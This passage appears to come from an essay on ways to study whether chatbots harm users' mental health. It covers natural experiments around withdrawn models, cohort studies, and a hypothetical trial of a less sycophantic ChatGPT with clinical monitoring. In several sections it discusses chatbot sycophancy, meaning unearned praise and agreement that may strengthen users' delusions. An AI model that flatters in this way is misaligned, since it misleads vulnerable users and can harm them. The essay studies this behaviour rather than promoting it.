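Companies often release a new feature to some users before others. If they chose the first group at random, the release would also be an experiment. The Dutch suicide-prevention trial used a similar staged rollout, area by area.

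A company could also study rare outcomes this way. With about a million people in each group, it could detect a fall from 0.07% to 0.06% in the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania.

But it would have to look for those signs outside the chat. Suppose the new feature makes the chatbot question strange beliefs. Some users would stop mentioning theirs, and the company's detection system would then show an improvement even if nobody was better. Surveys or health records would avoid this problem. A staged release also can't measure slow effects, because the comparison group disappears once everyone has the feature.

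### When a company changes its product anyway

In a natural experiment, something outside the researchers' control changes people's exposure. The researchers compare what happened before and after the change, or compare people who were subject to a rule with people who were not. The study adds no risk because the change would have happened without it.

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, collected 30 cases in which a company altered or ended people's relationships with a chatbot. These included OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025 and a decision by Character.AI to bar under-18s from open-ended chat. For 19 of them, the team analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. In simplified form, the model is

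$$y_t = \alpha + \beta t + \theta D_t + \psi D_t t$$

Here $y_t$ is the log-odds that a post on day $t$ expresses, say, anxiety, and $D_t$ is 0 before the change and 1 from day 0 onwards. $\beta$ is the trend before the change, $\theta$ is the sudden jump, and $\psi$ is the change in trend afterwards. The full model also included posts from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to control for events that affected everyone.

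After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by an estimated 11.5% (95% interval −1% to 25%). The increase in suicidal expression was larger when the change removed or restricted something people relied on to keep the relationship going.

These figures describe posts rather than individual patients. A shutdown may bring grieving users to a forum they seldom visited, so the average post can become sadder even if no individual does. A classifier that relies on short phrases might also mistake talk of a chatbot's "death" for suicidal thoughts. For most types of change, Do and colleagues included only cases with a documented backlash, so their sample favours upsetting changes.

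Other research supports the idea that people experience these changes as a loss. Replika removed erotic role-play without warning in February 2023, and *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treats the removal as a natural experiment, comparing Reddit posts from before and after. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), sadness and language suggesting poor mental health were more marked after Replika's change than after OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5.

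But distress at losing a chatbot doesn't show whether the chatbot was good or bad for people. Heavy drinkers who stop suddenly can have seizures, even though alcohol is harmful. These natural experiments mainly measure the harm of withdrawal, so they are most useful for planning protective trials, because abruptly making a beloved chatbot colder could cause the distress a trial is meant to prevent.

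An age limit allows a sharper comparison. Someone who turned 18 just before Character.AI's rule took effect kept open-ended chat, while someone a month younger lost it. If $a$ is age and $Y$ is, for example, the number of visits to a psychiatric emergency department, the effect of access at 18 is

$$\lim_{a \downarrow 18} E[Y \mid a] - \lim_{a \uparrow 18} E[Y \mid a]$$

Other things change at 18, including which mental-health services people can use, so researchers would have to subtract the gap that existed between the same ages before the rule. They would also need to know who used the app, and teenagers who lied about their age would make the result less clear.

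An outage is closer to a random interruption, because neither the company nor the user plans it. But most outages last only hours, so researchers could use them to study little beyond short-term effects, such as whether people sleep more when ChatGPT is down.

### Early signs instead of crises

A short trial can measure the changes that precede a crisis and end before one develops. Morrin suggests asking people after each conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how much they want to continue, then checking how they sleep that night. Each participant could use an ordinary chatbot on some evenings and a less agreeable one on others, in random order. Comparing people with themselves would make differences in personality or illness matter less, although the effect of one evening might carry over to the next.

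These signs are useful only if they lead to crises. In the 1980s, cardiologists gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, an early sign of danger, but a randomised trial then showed that two of the drugs increased deaths. Similarly, a chatbot that lowered people's certainty might do nothing to prevent psychosis, or it might make them anxious.

### Following people before they fall ill

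A prospective cohort study can test whether early signs predict crises. Researchers enrol people while they are well and follow them, without assigning them to any intervention. Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases, invite patients to donate their transcripts and link these to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. Researchers could also recruit consenting patients for supervised experiments on sycophancy or on how a chatbot should end a conversation.

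The cohort would need to include people who never have a crisis, or it would repeat the weakness of the 19 donated chat logs. Clinics for young people at high risk of psychosis would be a good place to start. About a fifth to a quarter of their patients become psychotic within three years, so 500 patients would yield about 100 to 125 cases of psychosis. The clinics already monitor these patients.

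Two studies show why following people over time matters. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports lower well-being among people who used chatbots for companionship, particularly those who used them intensively, but a single survey can't show which came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users twice. Among those who continued, intensity of use at the first survey had no detectable direct link to well-being at the second (a coefficient of 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.11). The paper argues instead for an indirect link, in which chatbot companionship reduces time with other people.

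A large cohort study could show how often crises happen among heavy users and whether sleep loss or heavy chatting usually comes first. But even that could not fully separate the chatbot's effect from that of an illness already developing.

### A trial in detail

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a less sycophantic chatbot slows the growth of questionable beliefs. It enrols 760 adults who have used ChatGPT for at least an hour a day over the past month. Half have had psychosis or mania but are currently well. The team interviews all candidates first and refers anyone who is psychotic, manic or in immediate danger to care instead of enrolling them. Each participant names a friend, relative or clinician whom the team may call, because a person who is losing touch with reality may not notice it.

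All participants install a browser extension. In the protective group, a second AI model edits ChatGPT's replies to remove unearned praise and agreement, much as *Sycophantic AI* did to make its neutral chatbot. In the comparison group, the replies arrive unchanged after the same short delay. The editing begins gradually, and the consent form says that the chatbot's tone may change. ChatGPT's original replies would remain in the conversation history, so the flattery might return. OpenAI could make the change more cleanly by adjusting ChatGPT itself.

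At the start, each participant chooses an idea that they have discussed with ChatGPT and that people close to them doubt. The main outcome is how much their certainty about it, on a scale from 0 to 100, changes over eight weeks. If such changes have a standard deviation of 22 points, detecting a 5-point difference between groups takes about 304 people per group, or 380 if a fifth drop out. The team also measures openness to counter-evidence, sleep and time with other people. At the end, a clinician who doesn't know which group each participant was in interviews everyone.

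The same monitoring applies to both groups. The thresholds here are illustrative, and a real team would set them after a pilot study.

| Sign | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Rises by 20 points in a week | Clinician calls within two days |
| Sleep, from a wrist tracker | Under four hours, two nights running | Clinician calls the next day |
| Conversation | Software detects suicidal intent or a plan to act on a delusion | Clinician calls at once, then the named contact |
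| Named contact | Reports a marked change | Clinician sees the participant that week |
| Clinician's assessment | Psychosis, mania or immediate danger | Participant leaves the assigned condition and gets care |

Most alerts would be false alarms. If 1% of participants were deteriorating in a given week, and the thresholds caught 80% of them but also flagged 5% of everyone else, the team would have to pay clinicians to make about 44 calls to find six people who were deteriorating.

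An independent board would also count confirmed deteriorations in each group. If the two versions were equally safe, each case would be equally likely to come from either group. The chance that at least 15 of the first 20 would come from the comparison group is

$$\sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 2\%$$

At that point the board would stop the trial and offer everyone the protective version. It would apply the same rule in reverse if the protective group did worse. The board would step in far sooner under this rule than under the one in the skills-training trial for suicidal adults.

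### Is it fair to leave half with the ordinary chatbot?

The comparison group is the hardest part of this trial to defend. The team suspects that ChatGPT harms some vulnerable users, yet it recruits people likely to be among them and observes half of them as they keep using it. The team can reply that these people would have used ChatGPT anyway and are safer with a clinician checking on them.

That reply is not enough on its own, because the Tuskegee researchers had not given anyone syphilis either. They deceived the men and withheld a treatment they knew worked. The chatbot trial differs on both counts, because participants know what it is testing and nobody yet knows whether the edited version helps. If another trial showed that it does help, the team would have to offer it to everyone.

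The team should also tell both groups that chatbots tend to flatter. Judging by the experiment with warning labels, this probably wouldn't spoil the comparison. Payment shouldn't depend on how much participants chat, and the comparison group should get the edited version at the end if it proves safe.

The trial still couldn't show whether sycophancy can make a healthy new user ill, and the most absorbed users might never enrol. It also probably wouldn't measure any effect on full crises, because the clinicians' job is to prevent them.

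### Who has the conversations?

Companies hold the fullest records of what people and chatbots write to each other. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) trained simulated users on up to 160,000 real sessions with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the team works. They note that data on this scale includes rare expressions of crisis. Moore and colleagues, by contrast, worked from the donated logs of 19 people.

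OpenAI may also have data from its A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. It could compare the conversations of users who got the update early with those of other users on the same days. The early group may have been too small to show anything about crises, but the analysis would expose no one to further risk.

European law may soon give outside researchers some access to ChatGPT data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. OpenAI must meet additional duties by January 2027, including assessing risks to users' mental well-being, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that vetted researchers will then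 be able to request internal data to study such risks. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, will have a right only to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.

It is unclear whether this covers the relevant conversations. The designation rests on ChatGPT's web search, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and many private conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this is unsettled. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and can investigate related systems where applicable.

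The stricter duties also apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Replika reported just over 30 million registered users worldwide in 2024, so a companion app of that size would not be covered. Even with access to data, researchers still could not make OpenAI randomise a safety feature for an experiment.

Company grants could also pay for a small trial. In December 2025, OpenAI invited proposals for up to $2 million in grants for research on AI and mental health. But a grant doesn't by itself give researchers access to the company's records, and a team that hopes for a second one has a reason to soften its criticism of the funder. The same worry applies to joint studies such as the MIT and OpenAI trial, although that team did publish unflattering correlations.

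### Objections about privacy

A chat log can contain a person's diagnosis, affairs, debts and suicidal thoughts. It also describes spouses, children and colleagues who never agreed to take part. Removing names helps only a little, since anyone who had read about Brooks could recognise him from his mathematical theory. Linking the log to hospital records makes it more useful to researchers but also more damaging if it leaks.

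Morrin recommends collecting as little data as possible, storing identities separately from the records and letting researchers analyse the records only in secure systems. These precautions reduce the risk of a leak, but not the risk of a legal demand for the records, for instance from a former spouse in a custody dispute. In the United States, a federal certificate of confidentiality lets researchers refuse most such demands.

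Consent is also difficult. A manic person may happily donate a transcript that horrifies him a month later, so researchers should ask again once he has recovered and delete the transcript if he refuses. Consent is also a concern with public posts. The study by Do and colleagues needed no formal ethics review under the national guidelines they followed, but they accept that people grieving on Reddit may not have expected researchers to analyse their words. They published only results for whole communities.

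Researchers can answer some questions without reading the conversations. Zhao and colleagues asked participants in their follow-up survey to share records of how long they had spent on ChatGPT and how many messages they had sent. Of the 442 who answered, 326 agreed. The records were a useful check on self-reports. People in the two-week group reported a larger fall in use than those in the one-day group, but the records showed no detectable difference. Message timestamps would also show who was still sending messages at four in the morning, without revealing what they wrote.
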